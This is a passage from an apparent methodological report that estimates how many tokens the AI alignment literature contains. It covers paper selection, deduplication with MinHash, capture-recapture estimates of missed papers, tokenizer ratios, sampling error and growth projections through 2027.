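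Selecting documents by tag or keyword takes much less work. Arb Research collected every Alignment Forum post and every LessWrong post tagged "AI", although that tag covers far more than alignment. Its arXiv search for "alignment" also found papers on sequence indexing, an unrelated topic. Some academics write "steerability" instead, so Arb Research searched for that too. CSET left "distributional shift" out of its search terms because many areas of machine learning use it, even though it describes a real safety problem. This excluded irrelevant papers but also some relevant ones.

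Following citations can turn up papers that a keyword search misses because they use different terms. The review of value alignment checked 75 papers from the bibliographies of its first selection and found 44 of them relevant. It stopped after one round to keep the work manageable. Like the database that Claude read, this method misses most blog posts.

A trained classifier can sort millions of papers. To build ETO's classifier, staff labelled 2,806 articles based on their titles and abstracts. Software then applied 83 rules, mostly keyword searches, to these articles and 15,000 more, and a model learned from the resulting labels. Such a classifier reflects its makers' definition, including any uncertainty about it. When two people independently labelled 256 of the articles, they agreed on only 75%.

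A language model can follow a written definition and explain each decision. The conference study published the model's reasoning for every safety paper, which makes mistakes easier to find. But the study gave the model only titles and abstracts. Arb Research found "systematic omissions" in its own language-model filter, and eventually used a lenient filter and checked the remaining links by hand.

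### Precision, recall and large candidate pools

Of the test articles that ETO's classifier selected, 73.1% were relevant (its precision). It found 79.8% of all the relevant test articles (its recall). Making a classifier stricter usually raises precision and lowers recall.

Missed articles and wrongly included ones can partly cancel out in a count. If 1,000 articles are relevant, ETO's classifier finds 798 of them and wrongly adds about 294 others. The total of 1,092 is only 9% too high, even though more than a quarter of the selected articles are irrelevant. But this estimate holds only if relevant articles are as common in the full collection as they were in the test. They are usually much rarer, as they were for the classifier behind the 2022 dataset.

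In the conference study, the model classified only nine of 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety research. Even if all nine were misclassified, the model would have wrongly included 0.33% of that year's papers. At that rate, fewer than 190 of the 2,328 papers it classified as safety research across all years would be mistakes, or about 8%. The true figure could be higher, because recent conferences have more papers that are hard to classify.

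The same model could select mostly irrelevant articles if it were used on all AI research. ETO's 45,000 safety articles are about 2% of AI research, so the pool would contain roughly 2.25 million articles. If 5,000 of them are about alignment and the model finds 90%, it selects 4,500 relevant articles. A false acceptance rate of 0.33% adds about 7,500 irrelevant ones, which make up more than 60% of the selection. The 5,000 and the 90% are invented, but any small field in a pool this large has the same problem.

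It is therefore better to narrow the pool before judging individual papers. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), annotators read the titles and abstracts of 790 candidates from an archive of language-processing papers and found that 497, or 63%, focused on alignment. When so many candidates are relevant, a few mistakes do little harm. Checking a random sample of the final selection then gives an estimate of its precision. Recall is easier to measure by checking how many relevant papers from an independently compiled list appear in the selection, because a random sample of rejected papers may contain no relevant ones.

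### Removing duplicates

The first step is to compare URLs and identifiers. A program removes tracking codes and other parts of a URL that don't affect the content, and treats all versions of an arXiv preprint as one paper. It can also match Alignment Forum posts with their LessWrong copies, since both sites use the same identifier in a post's URL. Before deleting a copy, the program should combine the information from both, because the Alignment Forum copy shows that the post belongs to the curated site and the LessWrong copy may have more comments.

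Next, the program compares titles, ignoring differences in capitals, accents, punctuation and spacing. Two papers can share a title, so a matching title is not enough. ETO treats articles as duplicates if at least two of the title, abstract, reference list and digital identifier match, or if one of these matches along with the year or the authors' surnames. Before matching, it excludes any title, abstract or identifier that occurs more than ten times, because generic records cause many false matches.

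ETO also removes numbers from titles, which works badly for some alignment writing. Gwern's list includes the "AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison" for 2019, 2020 and 2021, all by the same author. Without the year, the titles are identical, so ETO's rules would treat the three reviews as one.

Matching titles also misses some duplicates in the same list. It would find both entries for "Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning", one a paper and the other a web page, but it would miss "When Your AIs Deceive You", which is listed with two different subtitles. "Risks from Learned Optimization" is listed once as a complete paper and once as an introduction.

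To find copies with different titles, a program has to compare the texts themselves. It breaks each text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words, then divides the number of sequences the two texts share by the total number of distinct sequences in the two. Changing one word in the middle of a 1,000-word post affects only five of its 996 sequences, so the old and new versions share 991 of 1,001 distinct sequences, a similarity of 99%. Two posts written independently share very few sequences, even if they cover the same subject.

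Comparing every pair of texts this way takes too long for a large collection, since 60,000 documents form about 1.8 billion pairs. MinHash makes it much faster by giving each text a short fingerprint. A hash function turns each word sequence into a random-looking number that is always the same for that sequence, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each text. Every sequence in two texts is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. If both texts contain the sequence that does, their smallest numbers match, and otherwise they don't. The probability of a match therefore equals the similarity of the texts. The share of matches across 128 hash functions gives an estimate of that similarity that is usually within a few percentage points.

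The program can avoid comparing most pairs by dividing the 128 numbers into 16 groups of eight. It compares two texts only if all eight numbers match in at least one group. For texts with a similarity of 80%, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − 0.8⁸)¹⁶, or about 95%. For texts with a similarity of 30%, it is about 0.1%.

Posts that announce papers need another check. Kirchner and colleagues say that a substantial fraction of blog posts, reports and newsletters also appear on the Alignment Forum, either in full or as announcements. If a 500-word post is copied almost entirely from a 10,000-word paper, the similarity is only about 5% because the paper is so much longer. Dividing the number of shared sequences by the number in the shorter text gives nearly 100%, which identifies the post as a duplicate. If the post is a new summary, the result is low and the post should count as separate text,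 although it describes the same research.

### Estimating what the lists missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. This method, called capture and recapture, also works with two lists of papers. If the lists contain n1 and n2 papers and share m of them, the estimated total is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose one list has 400 papers, another has 500, and 200 are on both. The first list contains 200 of the 500 papers on the second, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of the whole field, the field has 400 / 0.4 = 1,000 papers. The two lists together contain 700 different papers, so about 300 would be on neither list.

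The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a paper more likely to be on the other. If whoever compiled the second list copied papers from the first, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. With the same list sizes and an overlap of 300, the formula gives 667 papers, even if the real total is 1,000. The estimate is also too low when both compilers independently favour famous papers.

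Lists of alignment papers draw heavily on one another. Riedel and Deibel took papers from review articles, and one commenter thanked them for supplying papers the commenter would probably have missed. Kirchner and colleagues started from Riedel and Deibel's 2020 bibliography, so the StampyAI dataset also builds on it. An estimate of the literature's size based on the overlap between any two of these lists would probably be too low.

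Other errors make the estimate too high. If the program fails to recognize 50 of the 200 shared papers because their titles differ, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,333. Irrelevant papers that appear on only one list also raise the estimate, as do lists with different scopes, such as one of journal articles and one of blog posts, which share almost nothing. A better pair would be the conference papers and the database that Claude read, limited to the same conferences and years. The two projects found their candidates in different ways, but both used language models to judge them, so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

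### Material that no public count can include

Capture-recapture can only estimate the number of papers that had some chance of appearing on a list, which excludes internal documents at AI companies, private notes and unpublished results. Kirchner and colleagues describe semi-public manuscripts and instant messages as normal ways of exchanging ideas in the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published some of its conversations from late 2021, but most such discussions stay private. Arb Research also leaves out Discord chats and what it calls "gdoc samizdat", Google Docs that researchers pass around. It says its review is "off by some additional unknown factor" because it uses only public information.

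Companies' published papers don't show how much of their work remains unpublished. A LessWrong post about IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* calls counting papers a crude way to compare companies, partly because it can miss valuable work in other forms. A company might publish one paper from a project and keep hundreds of pages of failed experiments to itself. Most users couldn't give a model those pages, so for them the pages don't affect whether it can read the literature. The company could, and its model would then have more to read than any public count includes.

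## Converting documents, words and file sizes into tokens

After choosing the documents and removing duplicates, a researcher who has the full text can count its tokens by running a tokenizer on it. If only the number of documents, words or bytes is available, the researcher needs a ratio to convert it into tokens, and that ratio depends on the text and the model's tokenizer.

### How a tokenizer cuts up a sentence

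Many current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes its training as merging pairs of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. The program starts with the bytes that computers use to store characters. It finds the pair that occurs most often, adds it to the vocabulary as a new token, and counts again.

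The sentence "The dog eats the apples" has 23 characters, including spaces. GPT-2's tokenizer attaches each space to the word after it and merges only within words, so "h" followed by "e" is the only pair that occurs twice. A tokenizer trained this way on that sentence alone would merge the pair, leaving 21 pieces, and then find no other repeated pair. Many more pairs recur in a large training text. GPT-2's tokenizer learned " t" and "he", then joined them into " the" as its seventh merge.

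In *Understanding GPT tokenizers*, Simon Willison (2023) ran "The dog eats the apples" through the GPT-2 tokenizer and got five tokens, one for each word. The Spanish version, "El perro come las manzanas", takes eight, because the tokenizer was trained on less Spanish and has to build "manzanas" from " man", "zan" and "as". Rare English words also split. Roberts and colleagues found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between four and nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer, and alignment terms such as "corrigibility" probably split too. Tokens are chosen only by frequency, so the vocabulary can contain odd entries. GPT-2's has a single token for " davidjl", presumably because a Reddit user whose name starts that way posted more than 163,000 numbers in a counting forum.

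### Why technical text needs more tokens per word

Word counters usually treat anything between two spaces as one word. A 60-character link therefore counts as one word but takes about 20 tokens, at three characters per token. The formula "p(x|y)=0.5" also counts as one word, but may take a separate token for almost every one of its ten characters. Tables and code also tend to take more tokens per word than prose, because tables consist largely of numbers and separators, and code joins names with dots, brackets and underscores. A few such items can raise the average number of tokens per word a lot. If prose takes 1.3 tokens per word and one word in fifty is a 20-token link, the average rises to 1.67.

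Counting characters instead of words reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Playcode, an AI app-building company, counted the tokens in sample files with the tokenizer of older Claude models. Its results work out to 4.4 characters per token for English prose, 3.8 for a structured data file, 2.8 for a web page with its HTML code, and 2.7 for a Python program. Each figure comes from a single file, so the exact values mean little. Roberts and colleagues took 50 samples of each kind of text and found that essays had about 25% more characters per token than technical papers from arXiv.

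Token counts are harder to predict for code. In the same test by Roberts and colleagues, Python files were among the most compact texts, about level with essays. Indentation may explain some of the difference from Playcode's result, since newer tokenizers can store a long run of spaces as one token. The tokenizer's age matters more for code than for English. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, found that modern tokenizers improve on GPT-2's by less than 10% for English, while GPT-2's lags by 29 to 51% on programming languages. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) likewise found that the choice among GPT tokenizers matters most for code, and much less for ordinary English or math-heavy text.

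### The ratios behind published counts

Kirchner and colleagues' totals for the 2022 dataset imply 1.67 tokens per word. Harley-ml's totals for LessWrong posts, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, imply 1.79. OpenAI's rule of thumb gives only 1.33, and tests on plain English have found ratios at or below that. Gubler measured about 1.3 on web text with the tokenizer of gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 model. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports 1.22 to 1.26 for eleven tokenizers on clean English sentences.

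An old tokenizer can explain only a small part of the gap. If GPT-2's tokenizer needs up to 10% more tokens than a modern one for English, plain prose would come to up to about 1.43 tokens per word. Harley-ml's ratio is another 25% higher, which must come from the posts or from how Harley-ml counted words. Links, formulas, quoted code and unusual terms are the likely causes.

The tokenizer used for the 2022 total is uncertain. The dataset's code includes a script for counting tokens, count_tokens.py, and GPT-2's tokenizer was a common free choice at the time. If the script uses GPT-2's tokenizer, the 7% difference between the two ratios comes from the texts or the definition of a word. A newer tokenizer would give a slightly smaller total.

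Character counts are a safer basis than word counts for estimating tokens in alignment writing. The 2022 dataset has 351.8 million characters, or 3.94 per token. OpenAI's rule of four characters per token therefore gives 87.9 million tokens, which is 1.5% too few, while its rule of three quarters of a word per token gives 71.4 million, which is 20% too few. The word-based estimate is further off because the two rules together imply an average of 5.3 characters per word, including spaces, but words in this dataset average 6.6.

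Roberts and colleagues also call the word rule an oversimplification. When they picked 10,000 English words at random from a dictionary-like database, the tokenizers used 2.2 to 2.9 tokens per word. This shows how many tokens rare words can take, but the ratio would be far too high for a paper, since real sentences constantly repeat words like "the" and "of".

### Differences between current tokenizers

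For English prose, the tokenizers of OpenAI, Google and xAI give almost the same count. Anthropic's current one gives a much higher count. Playcode ran identical files through all of them in 2026, with these results relative to OpenAI's:

| Tokenizer | English prose | Web page | Python |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI (GPT) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| xAI (Grok 4.5) | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Google (Gemini 3 Flash models) | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
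| Anthropic, up to Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| Anthropic, from Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 1.50 |

The prose sample had only 2,115 characters, and a full-length alignment paper might give somewhat different ratios. Even before Anthropic's change, Roberts and colleagues found that the most and least compact of ten tokenizers differed by about 20 to 50% on technical papers and other ordinary text.

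OpenAI's tokenizer has been stable. Willison cites an experiment in which 31 test inputs totaled 44,794 tokens on each of seven models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family. A token count for GPT-5.5 should therefore also hold for those GPT-6 models.

When Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Tests on English text gave ratios near the top of that range or above it. Playcode measured 1.34 on prose, and Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, measured 1.46 on the model's system prompt (Anthropic's standing instructions to it). OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* reports an increase of 32 to 34% for prompts of 10,000 tokens or more, although it compares real traffic rather than identical texts. Fable 5.1 still uses this tokenizer, and Anthropic's *What's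 new in Claude Fable 5.1* gives the increase as roughly 30%.

Anthropic's *Models overview* equates a million tokens with about 750,000 words or 3.4 million characters for the older tokenizer, and 555,000 words or 2.5 million characters for the newer one. These figures imply an average of only 4.5 characters per word, which is too short for alignment writing. For the 2022 dataset, the newer tokenizer's word ratio gives 96 million tokens, while its character ratio gives 141 million.

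Adjusting an actual token count for differences between tokenizers is better. If the 2022 count of 89 million tokens used GPT-2's tokenizer, OpenAI's current tokenizer would produce between 81 and 89 million tokens from the same text. Current Claude models would use 1.40 times as many, or 114 to 125 million.

Future tokenizers may lower token counts again. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes one whose tokens can span several words. It needs about 6% fewer tokens than GPT-4o's tokenizer for English, but 3 to 22% more for code.

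### Errors from extracting the text

A tokenizer counts everything in a file, including code that readers don't see. The posts in the May 2026 LessWrong crawl total 880 million characters with their HTML markup, or 220 million tokens at four characters per token. Their words alone would come to about 101 million tokens at 1.67 tokens per word, so the markup more than doubles the count.

A research paper's token count depends on its format, because many papers exist both as a PDF and as LaTeX, the code used to typeset them. The LaTeX source contains formatting commands, private comments and sometimes drawing instructions for figures. A simple fraction is `\frac{a}{b}` in LaTeX, which takes 11 characters, while text copied from the PDF may contain just the two letters on separate lines. The LaTeX version uses more tokens but preserves the formula. PDF text can also include page numbers and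 repeated headers. There seems to be no published comparison of token counts for the two formats, so a careful count would include tokenizing a few papers in both.

Marin's *Dataset Card* describes a program that extracts text from ar5iv, an HTML version of arXiv papers. The program keeps equations and code but removes reference lists, footnotes, figure captions and author information. A reference list as long as the one in Kirchner and colleagues' paper makes a large difference to the token count, especially since names, years and links need more tokens per word than prose. Two projects could therefore collect the same papers and get totals that differ by a fifth or more.

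Data files add metadata and may include a second copy of a paper's abstract. File sizes are also measured in bytes, and a character can take more than one. In the most common encoding, a plain letter takes one byte but a curly quotation mark takes three.

Text extraction usually drops figures, even when a chart contains the main result. A model that accepts images can read them, but they add to the token count. In Willison's test, a large screenshot took 4,744 tokens with Opus 4.7 and 1,578 with Opus 4.6, because the newer model reads images at a higher resolution. A small image took just over 300 tokens with either model.

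A 30-page PDF took 56,482 tokens with Opus 4.6 and 60,934 with Opus 4.7, an increase of only 8%. The increase was probably small because the service also turns each page into an image, which takes about the same number of tokens with both models. If the text alone grew by 35%, it accounted for only about 12,700 of the 56,482 tokens, and the page images took the rest. Sending papers to Opus 4.6 as PDFs could then take more than four times as many tokens as sending their text.

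### One collection converted three ways

The StampyAI dataset has 14,271 documents and totals 471.6 million bytes. Some of those bytes are metadata, so at four bytes per token the text comes to less than 118 million tokens. If the metadata takes up 2,000 bytes per document, which is a guess, 443 million bytes of text remain, or 111 million tokens. The count would be higher with a tokenizer that averages fewer than four bytes per token, and with the current Claude tokenizer it could be well over 118 million.

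Converting file size to words first gives a lower estimate. At 6.6 characters per word, the average in the 2022 dataset, the files would contain about 72 million words, or 96 million tokens by OpenAI's rule. This is probably too low, for the same reason that the rule's estimate for the 2022 dataset was 20% too low.

The number of documents gives the worst estimate. The StampyAI dataset's 14,271 documents would total only 52 million tokens if they averaged 3,635 tokens each, as LessWrong posts do in Harley-ml's collection. But the dataset also includes papers and books, which are much longer. A document count is useful only when multiplied by an average length for the same kind of document.

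### Measuring the ratio from a sample

Someone who already has clean text may not need to estimate, because software can count the tokens. OpenAI's free tiktoken library runs on the user's own computer and can handle a collection of this size. For Claude, Anthropic's *Token counting is in beta* describes a free counting service that accepts text, images and PDFs, though its counts may be slightly off. The lowest limit in that early version was 100 requests a minute, so sending one request for each StampyAI document would take less than two and a half hours. Sampling saves work when the text still needs cleaning, or when a database lists papers without storing them.

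The first step is to separate the sources, because forum posts, papers, blogs and transcripts have different ratios. The researcher then draws documents at random from each source, extracts their text by the same rules as for the full collection, and runs the tokenizer on it. The ratio r is the total number of tokens in the sample divided by the total number of characters:

r = (t1 + t2 + … + tn) / (c1 + c2 + … + cn)

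To estimate the number of tokens in the whole source, multiply its number of characters by r, the sample's total tokens divided by its total characters. Averaging the ratios of individual documents instead would give short documents too much weight. Suppose a sample consists of a 1,000-character list of links with 500 tokens and a 99,000-character paper with 24,750 tokens. The sample has 0.2525 tokens per character, but the average of the two documents' ratios is 0.375, which would make the estimate almost 50% too high. *The African Language Tax* also sums the counts before dividing.

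A program can find the ratio's margin of error with a bootstrap. It draws a new sample of the same size from the documents in the original sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for the ratio.

If the total number of characters is unknown, the researcher can multiply the average number of tokens per document by the number of documents. Suppose a sample of 100 papers from a database of 4,000 has an average of 20,000 tokens per paper, with a standard deviation of 15,000. The estimate is 80 million tokens. The standard error of the average is 15,000 / √100 = 1,500 tokens, so the 95% margin is about 2 × 1,500 × 4,000, or 12 million. A sample of 400 papers would halve the margin. When adding up independent sources, the researcher finds the margin for the total by taking the square root of the sum of the squared margins,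 so margins of 12 million and 5 million combine to 13 million.

This margin covers only random variation in which documents were sampled. A larger sample can't correct for leftover markup or missing figures, and changing the tokenizer can raise the total by 40%. The estimate should therefore be reported with its tokenizer, sampling margin and what was counted, for example "80 million tokens with OpenAI's current tokenizer, plus or minus 12 million from sampling, including references and appendices but not figures".

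## A current estimate of the total and its growth

As of late 2026, the core literature comes to about 170 million tokens and the broad literature to about 260 million. Adding everything else on LessWrong and the EA Forum gives an upper bound of about 460 million. These are middle values with wide ranges, and the core literature could be anywhere from 73 million to 425 million tokens. All figures assume OpenAI's current tokenizer. The tokenizer for current Claude models would produce roughly 1.4 times as many tokens for the same text.

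### The number of papers

Published counts of AI safety papers range from 608 to about 56,000, mainly because they use different definitions of the field. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) covers 608 publications, found by searching Scopus, a catalogue of peer-reviewed work, for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. This search misses preprints and papers that use only the word "alignment". ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author in the United States, and gives this as 21% of the total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, under a definition that includes work on fairness.

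Conference counts fall in between. *Whose Safety?* found 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 1,320 at three of those conferences in the same years. The other seven therefore seem to add fewer than 900, although the two studies define safety slightly differently. Both leave out workshop papers, rejected papers and preprints never submitted to a conference.

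*A genealogy of AI safety* counts preprints with a single combined search of arXiv, which counts each paper once even if it matches several terms. The search found 351 papers from 2021, 427 from 2022, 890 from 2023, 2,191 from 2024 and 3,813 from 2025, or 7,672 in all. If the annual number grows by 74% in 2026, as it did in 2025, this year will add about 6,600 papers and bring the total to about 14,300.

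The estimate ranges from 4,000 papers, the approximate size of the database that Claude read, to 14,000. The middle value of 8,000 assumes that 57% of the papers in the arXiv search are about alignment. The 57% is a judgement, but annotators accepted a similar share, 63%, of candidates from an archive of language-processing papers. Papers from before 2021 make little difference, since Kirchner and colleagues chose only 707 arXiv papers by hand in 2022.

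Including or excluding work on RLHF can change the count by thousands of papers. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports a separate keyword search for RLHF and related methods that found 3,130 papers from 2021 through 2025, including 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025.

### The length of a paper

There seems to be no published average length for alignment papers, so the estimate relies on data from other fields. In *Re2* (2025), a dataset of papers and reviews from AI conferences, most papers have between 6,000 and 16,000 tokens. The average could be near the top of that range or above it, because a few very long papers can raise it a lot. In a random sample of 100 papers from *Africa-Papers* (2026), a collection of academic writing from many subjects, the median was 11,536 tokens but the mean was 17,214.

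That mean is probably too high for alignment papers of the same length. The *Africa-Papers* sample averaged 7,745 words, at 2.2 tokens per word. The collection includes a lot of French, Arabic and Portuguese, which may partly explain the high ratio. At 1.67 tokens per word, the ratio in the 2022 alignment dataset, 7,745 words would be about 12,900 tokens.

Papers have also become longer. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) finds that language-processing papers posted on arXiv in 2026 have 67% more body text than papers from a major 2019 conference. Part of the gap comes from the mix of papers, since it falls to 36% among long-format papers alone. It falls to 14% after excluding sections on limitations, ethics and author contributions, which are now much more common. An average length from 2019 would be too low for today's papers, even though their main arguments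 are only a little longer.

The estimate uses low, middle and high values of 10,000, 15,000 and 25,000 tokens per paper. The high value allows for long appendices. Multiplying by the number of papers gives totals of 40 million, 120 million and 350 million tokens.

### The alignment share of the forums

LessWrong has about 61 million words of posts and about 96 million words of comments. Together they make about 210 million tokens at OpenAI's ratio of 1.33 tokens per word, or about 280 million at the ratio of 1.79 in Harley-ml's collection. A ratio of 1.6 is a reasonable middle value, allowing for Harley-ml's old tokenizer, and gives 97 million tokens of posts and 154 million of comments.

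Tags give a rough idea of how much of this is about alignment. In August 2026, 20,017 LessWrong posts had the tag "AI", or about 43% of the site's posts, which probably numbered about 47,000. But the tag also covers product news, forecasts and AI art. Among narrower tags, interpretability had 1,493 posts, AI control 771, inner alignment 433 and agent foundations 345. The counts for ten such tags, including these four, add up to 4,972.

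Adding up the ten tags' totals can miscount posts. A post on using interpretability to catch a deceptive model could have three of the tags, while another alignment post might have only the general AI tag. The number of alignment posts could therefore be anywhere from a few thousand to nearly 20,000.

Length matters too, since alignment posts tend to be longer than average. The share of LessWrong's post text that is about alignment is:

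share = a × f × l

Here a is the share of posts with the AI tag, f is the fraction of those that are about alignment, and l is the length of an alignment post relative to the average post. All three estimates use a = 0.43. The middle estimate, with f = 0.7 and l = 1.5, is 45% of the tokens, or 44 million. The low estimate, with f = 0.6 and l = 1.2, is 31%, or 30 million. The high estimate, with f = 0.9 and l = 1.6, is 62%, or 60 million.

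Both f and l are guesses, but they can be checked against StampyAI's files. Its Alignment Forum posts and selected LessWrong posts came to 137 million bytes around November 2023, or at most 34 million tokens at four bytes per token. After three years of new posts, the total should be well above that, so the low value of 30 million is plausible only if much of StampyAI's selection was metadata or off-topic. Anyone with the LessWrong crawl could replace the guesses by reading 200 random posts with the AI tag. If 70% were about alignment, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

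The share is harder to estimate for comments, but it is probably lower because much of the discussion took place before AI dominated the site. In 2021, none of LessWrong's main subjects accounted for more than 30% of posts, and the surge in AI posts began only in April 2022. Shares of 10%, 20% and 35% give 15, 31 and 54 million tokens of alignment comments.

The EA Forum adds less. StampyAI's selection from it is 28.7 million bytes, or about 7 million tokens, which is the middle value in this estimate. The low value is 3 million, in case many of the posts also appear on LessWrong, and the high value is 15 million, to allow for posts that StampyAI missed or that appeared later.

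### Blogs, reports, books and transcripts

StampyAI's blogs, individually chosen documents, video transcripts and smaller sources total 158 million bytes, or about 39 million tokens. Removing metadata and off-topic texts might reduce this to 30 million, the low value. The files are about three years old and the field has grown a great deal since, so the middle value is 60 million and the high value is 120 million. These are the weakest figures in the estimate because nobody seems to have counted this writing more recently.

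AI companies' blogs add little to the total. By one count, OpenAI's blog had 59 publications from 2016 to 2025 and Anthropic's had 86 from 2021 to 2025. Even at 10,000 tokens each, these would add only about 1.5 million tokens.

### The three totals

All figures in this table are in millions of tokens:

| Source | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Papers | 40 | 120 | 350 |
| LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts about alignment | 30 | 44 | 60 |
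| EA Forum posts about alignment | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| **Core literature** | **73** | **171** | **425** |
| Blogs, reports, books, newsletters and transcripts | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| LessWrong comments about alignment | 15 | 31 | 54 |
| **Broad literature** | **118** | **262** | **599** |
| Everything else on LessWrong and the EA Forum | 187 | 200 | 211 |
| **Upper bound** | **305** | **462** | **810** |

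In the middle column, the row for everything else on the forums includes about 31 million tokens for the whole EA Forum, minus the 7 million already counted. The high column uses 60 million because the crawl of that forum is incomplete. The row changes little from column to column, since classifying more of a forum as alignment leaves less for this row.

The low total adds up the lowest estimate for every source, and the high total adds up the highest. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the broad literature would probably fall between about 190 and 410 million tokens. But the errors aren't independent, because a looser definition of alignment lets in more papers, posts and comments together. The wider range is therefore safer for anyone who hasn't settled on a definition.

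The Alignment Forum has no row of its own because its posts also appear on LessWrong. Some duplication remains between papers, posts and blogs, and the middle values include no separate deduction for it.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the middle estimate of 262 million tokens for the broad literature and changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Values tried | Broad literature (millions of tokens) |
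|---|---|---:|
| Number of papers | 4,000 to 14,000 | 202 to 352 |
| Tokens per paper | 10,000 to 25,000 | 222 to 342 |
| Tokenizer | OpenAI's to current Claude's | 262 to 367 |
| Blogs, reports, books and transcripts | 30 to 120 million tokens | 232 to 322 |
| Alignment share of LessWrong comments | 10% to 35% | 246 to 285 |
| Alignment share of LessWrong post text | 31% to 62% | 248 to 278 |

The total depends most on the number of papers. If the estimate used ETO's 56,000 articles instead of 8,000 alignment papers, the papers alone would come to 840 million tokens and the broad literature to 982 million, more than the highest upper bound in the table of totals. The estimate leaves those articles out because they belong to a much larger field, but a user who wants a model to read everything about AI safety would have to include them.

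The length of a paper matters almost as much and is much easier to measure. A random sample of 100 alignment papers would probably narrow the range to a few thousand tokens. The alignment share of LessWrong posts involves the most guesswork of any forum figure, but it changes the total by only 30 million tokens.

### How fast the literature is growing

The arXiv search found nearly eleven times as many papers from 2025 as from 2021, which is growth of about 82% a year. Half of the papers it found from those five years were from 2025. Growth at conferences has been even faster. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 31 safety papers in 2021, 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, with the year still incomplete.

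Under ETO's broader definition, the field grew by 312% from 2018 to 2023, or about 33% a year. The steepest increases in the other counts came after that period.

The number of researchers has grown more slowly than the number of papers. A survey of safety organizations put the field at the equivalent of 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% growth a year. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical work. Producing all 3,813 papers from 2025 would have required more than six papers from each of them, so other people must have written many of the papers. One reader objected that the survey misses people who work on safety at universities and other organizations not labeled as safety organizations.

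Most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations. In the conference data, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a connection to a tracked safety organization or funder, but only 150 of 954 did in 2026. A collection that follows only the dedicated safety organizations will cover a shrinking part of the literature.

LessWrong is growing slowly by comparison. The number of posts, excluding event announcements, rose by 55% in just under four years, or about 12% a year. The alignment part has probably grown faster, because posts on other subjects stayed roughly constant during the 2022 surge in AI posts.

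If as many papers appear in 2027 as in 2026, they will add about 56 million tokens. If the annual number rises by another 74%, they will add about 97 million. If everything else grows by 12%, a rough forecast for the broad literature is 335 to 376 million tokens by the end of 2027, an increase of 28 to 44%. At that pace it would double in two to three years.

Anyone who needs the total after June 30, 2027 should redo the estimate. By then the middle value will probably be 15 to 20% too low, and newer conference counts should be available.

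### AI-written text

Part of the growth comes from AI systems that write papers or help people write them. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026) reports that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October.

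A limit per person doesn't cap total submissions, because the number of submitters can also grow. It also restricts productive researchers along with careless ones. An earlier rule targets bad papers more directly. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that arXiv now bans scientists for a year if their papers contain invented references or other obvious signs of AI-generated content.

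Computer science, where most technical alignment papers appear, seems to have more AI-written text than other fields. Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of newer papers a language model had modified by comparing their word frequencies with those of pre-ChatGPT papers and model-modified text. Among the papers they studied, the estimate was highest for computer science on arXiv. In a later test, a developer ran an AI-text detector on the full text of 12,750 arXiv papers. It flagged about 39% of those from January 2026, and 65% of computer science papers at the peak. The developer had tuned it to avoid false alarms, and it flagged only about 0.4% of pre-ChatGPT papers.

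Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, found that AI-generated text has risen substantially in both research papers and reviews of earlier work, and that the rate is higher in reviews. The higher rate in reviews is a particular problem for a count meant to measure knowledge, because a review mostly restates, in new words, results that the count already includes.

Forums have the same problem but filter more of it out. Raemon reports in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new LessWrong users a day submit posts about having discovered some emergent process while talking to a language model, usually in text that looks AI-generated. That would be 3,650 to 7,300 posts a year, compared with the about 4,000 a year that the site has added since 2022. The May 2026 crawl includes only approved posts, so LessWrong's moderators have kept much of this text out of the estimate.

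The number of papers in the safety search more than quadrupled from 2023 to 2025, while arXiv's monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years. arXiv's overall growth can therefore explain only part of the increase in safety papers. The rest must come from greater interest in safety, or from authors who now describe their work in safety terms.

AI-written text also isn't necessarily worthless. A researcher may use a model to improve the English in a report of a careful experiment, and the agents that Chen and colleagues studied found methods that worked. Excluding every paper that a detector flags would therefore discard real results, while keeping any paper that a person wrote alone, even if it adds little. Judging whether each paper contributes something new is better, but takes much more work.

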